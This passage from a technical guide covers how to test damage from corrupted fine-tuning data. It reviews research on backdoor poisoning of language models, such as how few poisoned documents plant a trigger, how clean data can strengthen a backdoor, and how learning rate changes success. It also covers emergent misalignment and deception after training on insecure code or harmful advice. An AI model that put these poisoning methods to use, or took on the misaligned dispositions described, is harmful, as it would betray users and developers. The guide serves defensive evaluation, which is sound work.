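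Adding wrong answers keeps all the correct ones but makes training longer. At the 50% dose, the model goes through twice as many examples, and longer training can itself do harm. *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge* (2025) found that LLaMA-3 models did best after fine-tuning on 240 examples and often got worse with more, whatever the type of data. A tester who adds 6,000 wrong answers therefore needs a control with 6,000 extra correct ones. The choice of questions also matters, because wrong answers to the original questions give the model two conflicting targets for each, while wrong answers to new questions widen the range of topics.

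Replacing clean examples with corrupted ones is usually the better default for testing robustness to accidental errors, because those errors occur within a dataset's existing examples. Adding corrupted examples to the clean data is closer to what an attacker does.

### Why a percentage can be the wrong unit

Careless mistakes tend to increase with the size of the dataset, so it makes sense to set their amount as a percentage. Researchers used to describe attacks as percentages too. This made large models look safer, because they train on more text and an attacker would have to supply a fixed share of it.

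*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption on pretraining, the long first stage of training a language model. The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights. They used about 20 tokens (word fragments) per weight at every size, and also tried half and twice that amount for the two smaller sizes. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the text and ran every combination with three seeds. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger and then random tokens, to train the model to write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise.

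The measure of success was how much the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output. Perplexity rises as text becomes harder to predict, and an increase of 50 meant noticeably damaged text. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, but no attack succeeded with 100. The 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the training text for the 600-million-weight model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-weight model. The attack worked about as well on the larger model, even though the poisoned share of its training text was more than 20 times smaller.

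The pattern held in a second pretraining experiment, where the researchers taught a half-trained model with 6.9 billion weights to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoning rate from 0.1 to 5%, and the attack's success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had processed so far. Packing many of them into one *batch*, the group of examples used for a single update of the weights, made each one less effective. Souly and colleagues suspect that a backdoor needs a certain number of successive updates to form.

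They then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model with 8 billion weights, to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger was present, and varied the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. The number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share of the data. They fitted a formula to these runs and estimated that an 80% *attack success rate* (the share of triggered prompts on which the unwanted behaviour appears) takes about 30 poisoned examples in a set of 1,000 and about 34 in a set of 100,000. These numbers are only a guide, because the formula depends on choices made in the fitting. In a language-switching experiment with OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, the success rate passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples in sets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000. That range is 5–9% of the smallest set and 0.05–0.09% of the largest.

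The number of poisoned examples needed still depends on how the model is trained. When Souly and colleagues raised the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, to 16 times its lowest setting, the number that GPT-3.5-turbo needed fell from 90 to 20. Poisoned examples placed at the start of Llama's fine-tuning had little lasting effect, because the clean examples that followed mostly removed the backdoor. A tester who changes the learning rate or the order of the data along with the number of poisoned examples can therefore wrongly attribute the resulting difference to the number.

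The count also depends on the behaviour. Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentCall*, fine-tuned a model with 4 billion weights 161 times, trying to make it take an extra, harmful action whenever a trigger was present. They varied the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately. Below 750 poisoned examples, the backdoor never formed, even when nearly half of the data was poisoned. Near the threshold, luck decided the outcome. Four runs that differed only in their random seed ended with attack success rates between 23 and 99.7%, although their training losses were almost identical. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), poisoning 0.1% of the pretraining text left a working backdoor, while rates of 0.01 and 0.0005% left one that appeared on at most 1.4% of prompts after later training, with one seed per rate. The figure of 250 documents therefore applies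 to a simple behaviour, and nobody should use it as a general safety limit. (Whether backdoors survive later training is a matter for the section on deliberate poisoning.)

### Clean data can strengthen a backdoor

Souly and colleagues found that extra clean data made little difference. In a different setting, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that an attack can fail completely without extra clean data but work with it.

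Their main experiment used Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights. They instructed it to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German words. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of Qwen3-8B on 5,000 of these lists and asked it ordinary questions, such as a request for a short story. It never answered in German, even when the question mentioned Michael. They then added 100,000 clean lists, which the model had written for other users without the German instruction. The copy trained on the mixture gave German answers to 72% of the questions that mentioned Michael, and to none that mentioned another name or no name.

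They also kept the training set at 30,000 lists and varied the poisoned share. The rate of German answers was zero with no poisoned lists, peaked at 58.7% when 30% were poisoned, and fell back to zero when all were. The exact position of the peak is uncertain, because in a second set of runs the rate at 30% poisoned was only 36.7%, and the highest average came at 35% poisoned.

Adding clean data also lengthens training, so Clarke and colleagues had to rule out the extra training as the cause. They trained one group of models on the 5,000 poisoned lists for as many updates as the largest mixture had received, and these models still never answered in German. Models trained on 100,000 poisoned lists without clean ones answered at most 4% of questions in German. The researchers made this comparison only at the two ends of the series, but other experiments support their conclusion. In one, they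 trained a small network to classify handwritten digits, and gave 500 of the training images a white patch in the corner and the false label "7". They then tested the network on patched images of kinds of digit that had never had the patch in training. It classified 9.8% of these as 7s, or 60.5% after the researchers added 9,000 clean examples of the kinds of digit they had mislabelled. When they instead added 9,000 correctly labelled examples of the other digits, the figure fell to 6.2%. Every run had the same number of updates, so the kind of clean data matters as well as the amount.

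### A regression model of the effect

Clarke and colleagues explain their result with a simple regression. Every poisoned example has two features, the task (continuing a list) and the trigger (the name). They always occur together, so nothing in the poisoned data shows which of them the German answers depend on.

The model links part of the trait to the task, *b*_task, and part to the trigger, *b*_trig. To fit the poisoned examples, the two parts must add up to the full trait. Fine-tuning also tends to keep a model close to its starting point, which the regression represents as a penalty, *a* × *b*_task² + *c* × *b*_trig². Because the task shapes the whole prompt and the trigger, a name, is only one word in it, Clarke and colleagues assume that linking the trait to the task takes a much smaller change to the model, so *a* is much smaller than *c*. With poisoned data alone, the fit with the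 smallest penalty links almost the whole trait to the task. An ordinary question about Michael contains the name but not the task, so the model answers in English.

A clean example contains the task without the trait, which makes linking the two more costly. With *n*_c clean examples, the penalty on the task rises from *a* to *a* + *q* × *n*_c. Here *q* measures how well the clean examples match the poisoned ones, from 0 for unrelated data to 1 for a perfect match. If *n*_p is the number of poisoned examples, the share of the trait linked to the trigger is

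*L* = 1 / (1 + *c*/*n*_p + *c*/(*a* + *q* × *n*_c)).

For illustration, Clarke and colleagues set *a* to 50 and *c* to 1,500. With 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones, *L* is about 0.03. Adding 100,000 perfectly matched clean examples raises it to 0.76, while adding unrelated data leaves it at 0.03. This agrees with a further experiment, in which the German answers disappeared when they replaced all the clean number lists with general instructions and answers.

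The formula also accounts for the rise and fall at a fixed total, because *L* is small when either kind of example is scarce. It puts the peak at 50% poisoned data when the clean data is perfectly matched, and lower when the match is worse. The observed peaks at 30 and 35% would require fairly poorly matched clean lists, but the researchers built both kinds of prompt in much the same way, so the regression may put the peak in the wrong place.

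The regression also implies that a minimum number of poisoned examples is needed. However much clean data the tester adds, *L* cannot exceed 1/(1 + *c*/*n*_p), which is small when there are few poisoned examples. In the experiments with 100,000 clean lists, 400 poisoned lists had no effect. With 500, the model gave German answers to 18% of the questions about Michael, and with 1,500 it did so for 70%. These runs used batches of 128 examples. With batches of 64 or fewer, 500 poisoned lists never worked, probably because most batches then contained none of them. The regression has no batches, so it can't explain this. It also doesn't explain why another model, Gemma-3-4b-it, learned the German answers from 50,000 or more poisoned lists without any clean data.

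### How far this qualifies the near-constant count

The two results may be compatible, because every attack Souly and colleagues tested included clean examples that contrast with the poisoned ones. In their harmful-request experiment, the training data contained equal numbers of poisoned examples and harmful requests that the model refused because the trigger was absent. The clean data they varied consisted of harmless instructions. In their pretraining runs, billions of tokens of ordinary text supplied the contrast. When matching clean data is plentiful, its term in the formula above almost vanishes, and *L* depends almost entirely on the number of poisoned examples. This may be why Souly and colleagues found a near-constant count, while Clarke and colleagues may have worked with less matching clean data, where its amount still affects *L*.

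Clean data also affects where the behaviour appears. Pallakonda and colleagues found that 31 of 36 successful backdoors appeared on at most 2% of prompts without the trigger when poisoned examples did not outnumber clean ones, but only 7 of 27 did when poisoned examples were the majority.

The strengthening effect has limits. Clarke and colleagues tested it mainly on two small models, and many of their poisoned examples carried the trait only in hidden form. They did not find the effect with a set of risky financial advice, where the bad content is in plain view and the poisoned examples alone made models misaligned. With 1,500 pieces of risky advice and no trigger, 19 to 25% of answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. Adding 30,000 ordinary instructions and answers reduced that to 3 to 6%. When the risky advice came with a trigger, 39 to 54% of answers given with the trigger present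 were still misaligned after the same kind of clean data was added.

Wrong health answers are much more like the financial advice than like lists of numbers, so adding correct answers should usually dilute their effect. But testers cannot assume that training only on suspect data is the worst case. If the suspect examples share a distinguishing feature, such as one supplier's template, the damage may appear only when the model is trained on the full mixture, and only on prompts with that feature.

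### General quality and the power law

Backdoors concern a few prompts. A developer may also want to know how much worse the model becomes on everything else. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, studied this by pretraining models with about 135 million to 1.3 billion weights. They inserted conversations in which the reply was either gibberish or a French translation of an English text. For each corruption rate ε, they compared the poisoned model with a clean one of the same size and training length, and measured the relative increase in perplexity on clean text, Δ. The results roughly followed a power law,

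Δ ≈ *C* × ε^*a*,

where *C* and *a* are constants fitted to the data and *a* was not a whole number.

A smooth model would give *a* = 2. Training on clean data alone puts the weights where the loss on clean data is lowest, and a small share of poison shifts them by a distance proportional to ε. Near that minimum, the clean loss rises with the square of the distance, so the damage is proportional to ε². For example, suppose a model has a single weight *w*, the clean data give a loss of *w*²/2, and the poisoned data give a loss of (*w* − 1)²/2. The clean optimum is *w* = 0. Training on the mixture minimises (1−ε)*w*²/2 + ε(*w* − 1)²/2, which is lowest at *w* = ε. The loss on clean data then rises from zero to ε²/2, so doubling the rate quadruples the damage. Halder and colleagues prove this for smooth models in general, provided that the clean loss curves upward in every direction at its minimum.

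The rule can fail in real training for two reasons. Training usually stops before the loss reaches its minimum, and away from the minimum a small shift in the weights causes damage proportional to ε. The loss may also be nearly flat in many directions, in which the model learns slowly and a little poison can move the weights a long way. With longer training, the model learns more of the clean signal in these directions but also more of the poison. In the theory, the balance between the two gives an exponent of 2β/(β + γ), where β describes how fast the unlearned clean signal shrinks during training and γ how fast the influence of the poison grows. If β is twice γ, the exponent is 4/3. Halder and colleagues prove this kind of law exactly only for a simplified model and present the link to language models as a hypothesis.

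The exponent *a* affects how much harm to expect at low error rates. Suppose 10% errors raise perplexity by 5%. At 1% errors, the increase would be 0.5% if *a* = 1, but only 0.05% if *a* = 2. In the pretraining runs, the fitted exponent changed with model size and training length, so a developer can't reuse an exponent fitted to another model. Extending a curve far below its lowest measured dose is risky for the same reason.

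For this kind of damage, the rate is the natural unit in theory, because the training loss is a weighted average of clean and poisoned losses with ε as the weight. But the experiments don't rule out that the count matters, because training length was fixed for each model size, so the count rose with the rate.

### A dose plan

The first part of the plan separates the effect of the corruption rate from the effect of the number of corrupted examples. With 6,000 health questions, the tester can use training sets of three sizes. The table cells give the corruption rates.

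| Size of training set | 60 wrong | 300 wrong | 600 wrong | 1,500 wrong | 3,000 wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 10% | 50% | – | – | – |
| 3,000 | 2% | 10% | 20% | 50% | – |
| 6,000 | 1% | 5% | 10% | 25% | 50% |

The bottom row is the ordinary replacement series, in which rate and count rise together. The column for 300 wrong answers holds the count constant while the rate falls from 50% at the top to 5% at the bottom. The three cells at 10% hold the rate constant while the count rises from 60 to 600. The count is the better unit if the damage is about equal down a column, and the rate is better if the damage is about equal across the 10% cells. Every model makes the same number of passes through its data, so that each wrong answer has the same number of chances to affect the weights. Training therefore takes longer on larger sets, and each size needs its own clean control. The table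 requires 11 corrupted sets and three clean ones.

In the second part, the tester keeps the same 300 wrong answers in a set of 6,000 examples and varies the 5,700 clean ones. The first version uses only correct answers to similar health questions, the second replaces half of those with general instructions, and the third replaces all of them. Each version needs a control in which correct answers replace the 300 wrong ones. The tester also trains on the 300 wrong answers alone, once for the usual number of passes and once for as many updates as the full set receives. If the wrong answers share a recognisable feature, such as a supplier's template, it is worth repeating the mixtures with that feature removed. When Clarke and colleagues removed the names from all their prompts, the German answers disappeared in all nine settings they tried.

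The spacing of the doses depends on what is being tested. To fit a power law, which is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic, the tester needs rates that are roughly evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, such as 1, 3, 10 and 30%. To test a deliberate attack, counts are more useful, such as 25, 50, 100, 250, 500 and 1,000 poisoned examples in training sets of 6,000 and 60,000. A backdoor tends to appear abruptly, so the tester can first locate the jump with one run per dose, then use most of the remaining runs to test more doses and seeds around it.

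## Training the comparison models

A corrupted-data test measures damage as the difference between two models, so the result depends as much on the comparison model as on the corrupted one. Testers can easily overstate or understate the harm done by the planted errors if they compare the corrupted model only with the starting model, which is the obvious choice because it needs no further training.

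### Why the starting model is not enough

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training even when every answer in the fine-tuning data is harmless. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites several studies that found this with ordinary examples from standard instruction datasets. Toxicity filters usually let such examples through.

In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) scored three versions of GPT-4o: the starting model, a copy fine-tuned on secure code, and a copy fine-tuned on code with undisclosed security holes. Higher scores are better.

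| Test | Starting model | Secure code | Insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness (TruthfulQA) | 75.5 | 83.0 | 63.5 |
| Deception | 51.4 | 50.0 | 26.9 |
| Ethical choices (Machiavelli) | 84.6 | 80.8 | 66.9 |
| Schreiber and Goldstein's alignment test | 91.8 | 90.4 | 77.0 |
| Refusal of harmful requests (StrongREJECT) | 99.0 | 99.0 | 98.1 |

Training on secure code raised the truthfulness score by 7.5 points. The insecure-code model scored 12 points below the starting model, and so 19.5 points below the secure-code model. Comparing it only with the starting model therefore understates the harm. On ethical choices, both kinds of training lowered the score, so the same comparison overstates the harm by about four points.

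The wrong baseline can also produce a misleading pattern across models. Among the open models Schreiber and Goldstein tested, those that started out better aligned lost more alignment when trained on insecure code (a correlation of −0.60). But starting alignment did not predict the gap between the insecure-code and secure-code versions (a correlation of −0.15, well within chance), so well-aligned models may lose more alignment under any fine-tuning.

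The tester still needs the starting model, because comparing two fine-tuned models doesn't reveal damage that both share. DeepSeek-V3.1, a large model, gave misaligned answers 22% of the time after training on secure code. To find out how much of that came from fine-tuning, the tester has to compare the fine-tuned model with the starting model.

### A clean control on the same prompts

In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open models, with 4 to 70 billion weights, on 13 datasets that cause emergent misalignment, such as wrong advice about law or finance. For 12 of the datasets, they also used a clean control with the same prompts but good answers. They tested all the models for eight kinds of bad behaviour, on questions outside the subject of the training data.

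The researchers measured each change as a share of the largest possible increase. If a behaviour appears at a rate *r* before training and *r*′ afterwards, the shift is (*r*′ − *r*)/(1 − *r*), so a rise from 20% to 60% counts as 0.5. The average shift was 0.233 for the harmful datasets and −0.023 for their controls. Fine-tuning on the same subjects with good answers therefore did little harm, and the bad answers account for almost all of the damage. For deception, the shift was 0.429 after bad answers and −0.114 after good ones, a gap of 0.543. The gap is larger than the first figure because the good answers made the models less deceptive than before training.

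Insecure code was the exception, since its control, secure code, has the same subject and format but different prompts. One model, Ministral-3-14B, shifted by 0.275 after training on secure code, more than the average for the harmful datasets. No other control produced a shift above 0.090. Domingues and colleagues therefore warn that part of this model's shift after training on insecure code may come from training on code in general.

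A matched control doesn't guard against training that barely affects the model. Qwen3.8-27B had an average shift of only 0.001, but Domingues and colleagues suggest that the limited reach of their fine-tuning, rather than robustness, may explain this. They used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. In this model, LoRA reached the attention components, which combine information from different parts of a text, in only 16 of 64 layers, although the training converged normally. The result is therefore not reliable evidence of how such a model would respond to another fine-tuning method.

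### Several seeds

Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open models on secure and on insecure code, with two random seeds. Each run made one pass through 5,400 examples, in about 40 updates. They tested the models on 240 unfinished sentences, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". Each model completed every sentence three times, and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 scored each model's 720 completions from 0 to 10 for alignment.

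The table gives the average score after secure code minus the average after insecure code, so a positive number means insecure code did more harm. A star marks a statistically significant difference. Only for runs with significant harm, the last column gives the share of the insecure-coding task that the model had learned at the last checkpoint before the harm appeared.

| Model | Weights (billions) | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Task learned before harm (seed 1 / seed 2) |
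|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 | +3.06* | +4.42* | 93.3% / 100% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 | +1.34 | +2.29* | – / 98.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 | +1.02* | +1.21* | 96.6% / 75.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 120 | +0.11 | +0.35 | – |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 | +0.99 | +2.06* | – / 87.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 70 | +0.33 | −0.37* | – |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 | +0.34 | +1.00* | – / 100% |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 30 | +0.29 | +0.24 | – |
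| GPT-OSS-20B | 20 | −1.46 | −0.48 | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8 | +0.07 | no result | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 8 | +0.22 | +0.18 | – |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 4 | −0.28 | +0.28 | – |

Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B became significantly misaligned with both seeds. Three other models did so only with the second seed. A tester who used only the first seed would have reported two vulnerable models, and one who used only the second would have reported five.

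The stars indicate whether 720 completions from one trained model differ from 720 completions from another by more than chance. They don't account for luck in training, and more completions would make the comparison more precise without showing what a second training run would produce. Domingues and colleagues trained each model only once on each dataset, so the narrow error margins in their study have the same limit, as they acknowledge.

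Schreiber and Goldstein made 23 comparisons, and about one in 20 would cross the usual significance threshold by chance. Chance may explain why Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct appeared to improve after training on insecure code with the second seed. When they corrected for the number of comparisons, six of the seven harmful results remained significant, including all four for the two consistent models.

Larger models tended to be affected more, with a correlation of 0.67 across the 12 open models and GPT-4o. But Schreiber and Goldstein concede that two models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-4o, could account for this correlation. Domingues and colleagues found no clear relation with size. In their study, the model with 14 billion weights had the largest shift, and one with 4 billion shifted slightly more than one with 32 billion. They tested nothing above 70 billion, so they can't rule out that the largest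 models are more vulnerable.

The "2 of 12" result applies to insecure code, a fairly weak cause of emergent misalignment, so it doesn't mean that most models withstand wrong answers. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* introduces datasets that produce the effect more consistently. When Schreiber and Goldstein switched to reckless medical advice, all 12 models they trained became misaligned, including the smallest.

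### Training length and learning rate

Schreiber and Goldstein saved checkpoints throughout training and looked for the last one at which the insecure-code model was not significantly worse than its secure-code control. They measured learning as the fraction of the total drop in code security that had occurred by a given checkpoint. In the seven runs with significant harm, the models had learned an average of 93% of the task by the last checkpoint without a significant difference. With the first seed, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93.3% after eight updates, or about 1,000 examples, before misalignment appeared.

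Two testers could use the same model and the same wrong answers and reach opposite conclusions because one trained for eight updates and the other for 40. Within one test, the clean and corrupted models may also train for different lengths if the tester stops each run when its validation score stops improving. The measured damage then includes the effect of unequal training. A safer method is to fix the number of updates in advance, matching the number the developer plans to use, and compare checkpoints at the same update.

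Schreiber and Goldstein recommend *early stopping*, ending training at a checkpoint before the harm appears. In five of the seven runs, this kept at least 90% of task performance. They conclude that emergent misalignment is an avoidable effect of overtraining. Their evidence supports this fairly well for insecure code, but finding "no significant difference" in 720 completions doesn't rule out a small one.

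Early stopping can also hide a problem without removing it. When Schreiber and Goldstein gave the early-stopped Qwen3-235B hostile instructions or instructions about code security, 43–48% of its completions were misaligned, compared with 52–53% for the fully trained model and 21–27% for the secure-code control. Early stopping worked better on DeepSeek-V3.1. Under an instruction to be evil, 45% of the early-stopped version's completions were misaligned, compared with 74% for the fully trained model and 36% for the control.

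Early stopping failed for models trained on reckless medical advice. Misalignment appeared after an average of 39% of the learning, this time measured by training loss, and no model completed 90% of the learning before becoming misaligned. Schreiber and Goldstein point out that reckless medical advice directly overlaps with test questions about harm and safety. A loss of truthfulness was easier to avoid. In four of six cases, the model could complete at least 90% of the learning before becoming less truthful. These results are more relevant to a developer with a health model, and they suggest that early stopping is weak protection against bad health answers.

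The learning rate also affects the alignment gap between models trained on insecure and secure code. OpenAI's fine-tuning service gave Schreiber and Goldstein no intermediate checkpoints for GPT-4o, so they lowered the learning rate to 3% of the default instead. The gap fell from 2.38 points to 0.56, while the model kept 97.7% of its performance on the task. They tried only one reduced rate, and the remaining gap was statistically clear.

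In image classification, one line of a configuration file was enough to turn a cost into an apparent benefit. Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026), in *TARE*, studied defences that try to remove a backdoor from a trained model. Researchers usually report the cost of such a defence as the drop in accuracy on clean images when they apply it to a poisoned model. Xu and colleagues also applied each defence to a *never-poisoned twin*, a model trained in the same way with almost no poisoned images (at most ten, because the benchmark software refuses zero) and no working backdoor. The difference between the two drops,

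(poisoned before − poisoned after) − (twin before − twin after),

measures how much more the defence costs because the model was poisoned. A defence called SAU cost the poisoned model 1.39 points and the twin 2.70. The difference is −1.31, so the 1.39 points can't be the price of removing a backdoor. But the formula doesn't isolate that price either, because the poisoned model started about two points lower and so had less accuracy to lose.

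Three defences against an attack called WaNet appeared to improve accuracy. The benchmark's settings for this attack delay the first cut in the learning rate until training ends, so the rate never falls and the model remains undertrained. When Xu and colleagues applied the three defences to the twin, its accuracy also rose, by 1.84 points on average. They then switched to a schedule that lowers the rate gradually. This raised the twin's accuracy before the defences from 91.50% to 94.18%, and the same defences then lowered it by 0.78 points. With the faulty schedule, the defences had partly completed the training. Of 48 papers on backdoor defences that Xu and colleagues read in full, two had based a claim of "no cost" on such undertrained models.

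The ranking of defences against any single attack hardly changes, since all of them start from the same poisoned model. But anyone who tests a repair method on a corrupted model should also run it on the clean control, or they may mistake the benefit of extra training for a successful repair.

### When wrongness is to blame

If a model trained on corrupted answers performs worse than a control trained on the same prompts with correct answers, the difference in answers caused the damage. The cause may not be that the answers were wrong, however, because wrong answers may also differ from correct ones in length, tone or how unusual they are.

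Training on unusual answers can misalign a model even when the answers aren't harmful. Woodruff (2025), in *Aesthetic Preferences Can Cause Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned models on unpopular tastes in areas such as art and music, and Bostock (2025), in *Will Any Crap Cause Emergent Misalignment?*, used harmless answers with a scatological theme. In both studies, the fine-tuned models gave some misaligned answers to unrelated questions. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, repeated the two experiments with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using 5,000 examples of unpopular tastes and 200 scatological ones. They asked each model eight open questions 150 times and used a language model, called a *judge model*, to score the answers. Of the coherent answers, 5.88% were misaligned after training on the aesthetic data and 4.52% after training on the scatological data. Another group had reported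 4.01% after training on harmful code.

If harmless data can produce a rate of 5%, the same rate after training on wrong answers is not evidence that the wrongness caused it. The exact figures are uncertain, since Gupta and colleagues got 8.02% instead of 3.72% for the same aesthetic answers when they changed the judge model. They also give no rate for the same model after training on ordinary answers, so their figures don't separate the effect of oddness from that of fine-tuning in general. Woodruff did vary the preferences, and concluded that their unpopularity was the cause. But *Will Non-Dual Crap Cause Emergent Misalignment?* tested another kind of strange but harmless answer and found no emergent misalignment.

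Some of the apparent harm may also come from the scoring. In *We Need a Better Way to Evaluate Emergent Misalignment*, Hao and Andrews (2026) fine-tuned a small model on several ordinary datasets and found emergent misalignment using the usual test. Very little remained when they stopped counting answers that merely drifted into fiction or gave mediocre advice.

To separate the effect of wrong answers from the effect of unusual ones, a tester needs a control model trained on unusual but harmless answers. For the health questions, these could be medically correct answers written in rhyme. The control answers should be about as unexpected to the model as the wrong answers. The tester can check this by comparing the loss on both sets before training. A higher initial loss usually means larger changes to the weights, so without this check one model may effectively receive more training than the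 other.

Whether an answer counts as wrong can also depend on the request. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) notes that in the original insecure-code study, models did not become broadly misaligned when the training prompts asked for insecure code for educational purposes. The code was equally insecure, but the user had asked for it. A tester who plants wrong answers can add a similar control, with prompts that ask for examples of bad advice to use in a class.

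Training on correct answers can also do harm. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four small models on answers that were appropriate in one setting, then tested them in another where the same behaviour would be harmful. Training on advice to choose farm animals by sex raised the rate of misaligned answers to questions about people at work from 0.6–3.4% to 29.2–51.1%. Training on advice to keep and share research data raised the rate on questions about private data from 0.2–2.4% to 11.9–31.2%. After training on factual descriptions of dangerous acts, such as animals leaping from cliffs, the two Qwen models went from under 7% to 17–18% on questions about human safety. The two Llama models started at 21–26% and rose by about six points.

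General alignment tests barely detected this. None of the fine-tuned models exceeded 2% on the standard questions for emergent misalignment. Adding up to 4,000 general safety examples to the 1,000 training examples did not reliably help with the privacy problem, but adding 50 good answers to privacy questions brought the rate back to its starting level.

Bakman and colleagues built the test questions to resemble the training examples, so these rates are not typical of clean data. Rewording the privacy questions lowered the rate but left it well above its starting level. They also found the effect in Dolly, a public instruction dataset. They selected 391 harmless examples that asked the model to choose between options, such as which vehicle to avoid for fear of a flat tyre. Models trained on these gave more unfair answers about groups of people than models trained on 391 random Dolly examples.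 The random sample controls for any general harm from training on Dolly.

Even correct training data can damage the clean control. If the control applied correct adult dosages to children, both it and the corrupted model would give dangerous answers, and the difference between them would look small. The tester should include questions about such related situations and compare the clean control's answers with the starting model's.

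Testers can reasonably attribute the harm to the answers being wrong if training on them does clearly more harm than training on correct answers or on equally unusual answers with harmless content, at the same stage of training and across several seeds. If the unusual answers do just as much harm, the result still matters to a developer whose data contains such errors, but fact-checking the training set won't be enough to prevent the damage.

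### A run table for a small budget

The first part of the dose plan in the previous section alone needs 14 training sets, or 42 runs if each set is trained with three seeds. A tester limited to 12 runs could use the following plan for the 6,000 health questions.

| Model | Training answers | Runs | What it is for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | none | 0 | Effect of fine-tuning in general |
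| Clean control | 6,000 correct | 3 | Baseline for all the other rows |
| Low dose | 600 wrong, 5,400 correct | 3 | Harm at a plausible error rate |
| High dose | 3,000 wrong, 3,000 correct | 3 | Harm under severe corruption |
| Unusual control | 3,000 correct but in rhyme, 3,000 ordinary correct | 3 | Harm from oddness instead of wrongness |

The unusual control and the high dose replace answers to the same 3,000 questions. All 12 runs use the same number of updates and learning-rate schedule, and every row uses the same three seeds.

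Three runs per row are enough to show large differences but can miss occasional failures. One of the three extra Llama-2 runs in *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* collapsed. If a third of corrupted runs fail like that, the chance that three runs include no failure is (2/3)³, or about 30%. With five runs, it is about 13%. After the first results, extra runs are most useful in the row where results differ between seeds.

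Saving checkpoints requires more storage and testing but no extra training. The tester can save five from each run and test the final ones first. If a corrupted model shows damage, the tester can find when it began by comparing the model's earlier checkpoints with the clean control's after the same number of updates.

With only six runs, it is usually best to train three clean controls and three models at the high dose. If no harm appears, lower doses of the same errors are unlikely to do much. Errors that share a recognisable feature are an exception, because Clarke and colleagues found that a backdoor can need clean data to form. If harm does appear, the tester knows that the planted answers caused it, but needs the unusual control to find out whether they did so because they were wrong.

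## Measuring the damage

Before training any of the models in the run table, the tester has to decide what to ask them and how to score the answers. A single score can hide serious harm, as in the hazard image example.

### What each measure misses

The obvious measure is accuracy on the trained task, here the share of new health questions that a model answers correctly. This does not detect harm outside that subject, as with the model trained on bad car advice. The result also depends on how the tester runs the model. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, fine-tuned two small models on 6,000 medical questions and varied the share of subtly harmful answers. One, Qwen3.5-9B, can write out its reasoning before it answers. After training on 75% harmful answers, the same weights gave harmful advice on 2% of new medical questions with reasoning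 on and 42% with it off. Developers often shorten or switch off reasoning to save money, so the tester should measure both settings.

Accuracy weights all errors equally, so a wrong approval date for a drug lowers the score as much as a tenfold overdose. Clinicians can grade wrong answers by the injury each could cause, but this is slow, and the worst errors may be too rare to appear in a small test.

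To measure refusal, testers send the model dangerous requests and count how many it fulfils. *SafeTuneBed* (Hossain, Vajpayee and Rambhatla, 2025), a toolkit for comparing defences against harmful fine-tuning, counts every answer without a stock phrase of refusal as a successful attack. It grades each answer's harm separately, from 1 to 5. Both measures are useful because an answer can comply without doing harm. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) asked two models for insults to use on a relative. One produced a mild remark about the economy and the other a list of abuse, but the automatic scorer recorded both as fulfilled requests.

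A model can give more harmful answers to harmless questions while still refusing dangerous requests. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on risky financial advice. It then gave many more harmful answers to harmless questions, but a standard test of dangerous requests showed no strong effect. Refusal did weaken in Kaplan's experiment, where Qwen3.5-9B, with its reasoning on, fulfilled 13% of harmful requests before fine-tuning, 21% after training on correct advice and 38% after training on harmful advice.

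Questions unrelated to the training data can reveal unplanned harm, but averaging over many kinds of behaviour can hide it. Kaplan tested seven kinds of behaviour in a preliminary run. After training on harmful advice, the overall score fell by 2.6 points, which was within the noise, but the score for turning down unneeded power and resources fell by about 18 points.

*Calibration* is the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. If a model is 80% confident in each of 100 answers, about 80 should be correct. Random label errors can spoil calibration without reducing accuracy. The formula for the noisy posterior shows that if 20% of the labels in a two-class dataset are flipped at random, a classifier that learns faithfully from them is only 80% confident even on items whose class is certain. But good calibration doesn't make a model safe, since a model that is right 60%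 of the time and 60% confident is perfectly calibrated.

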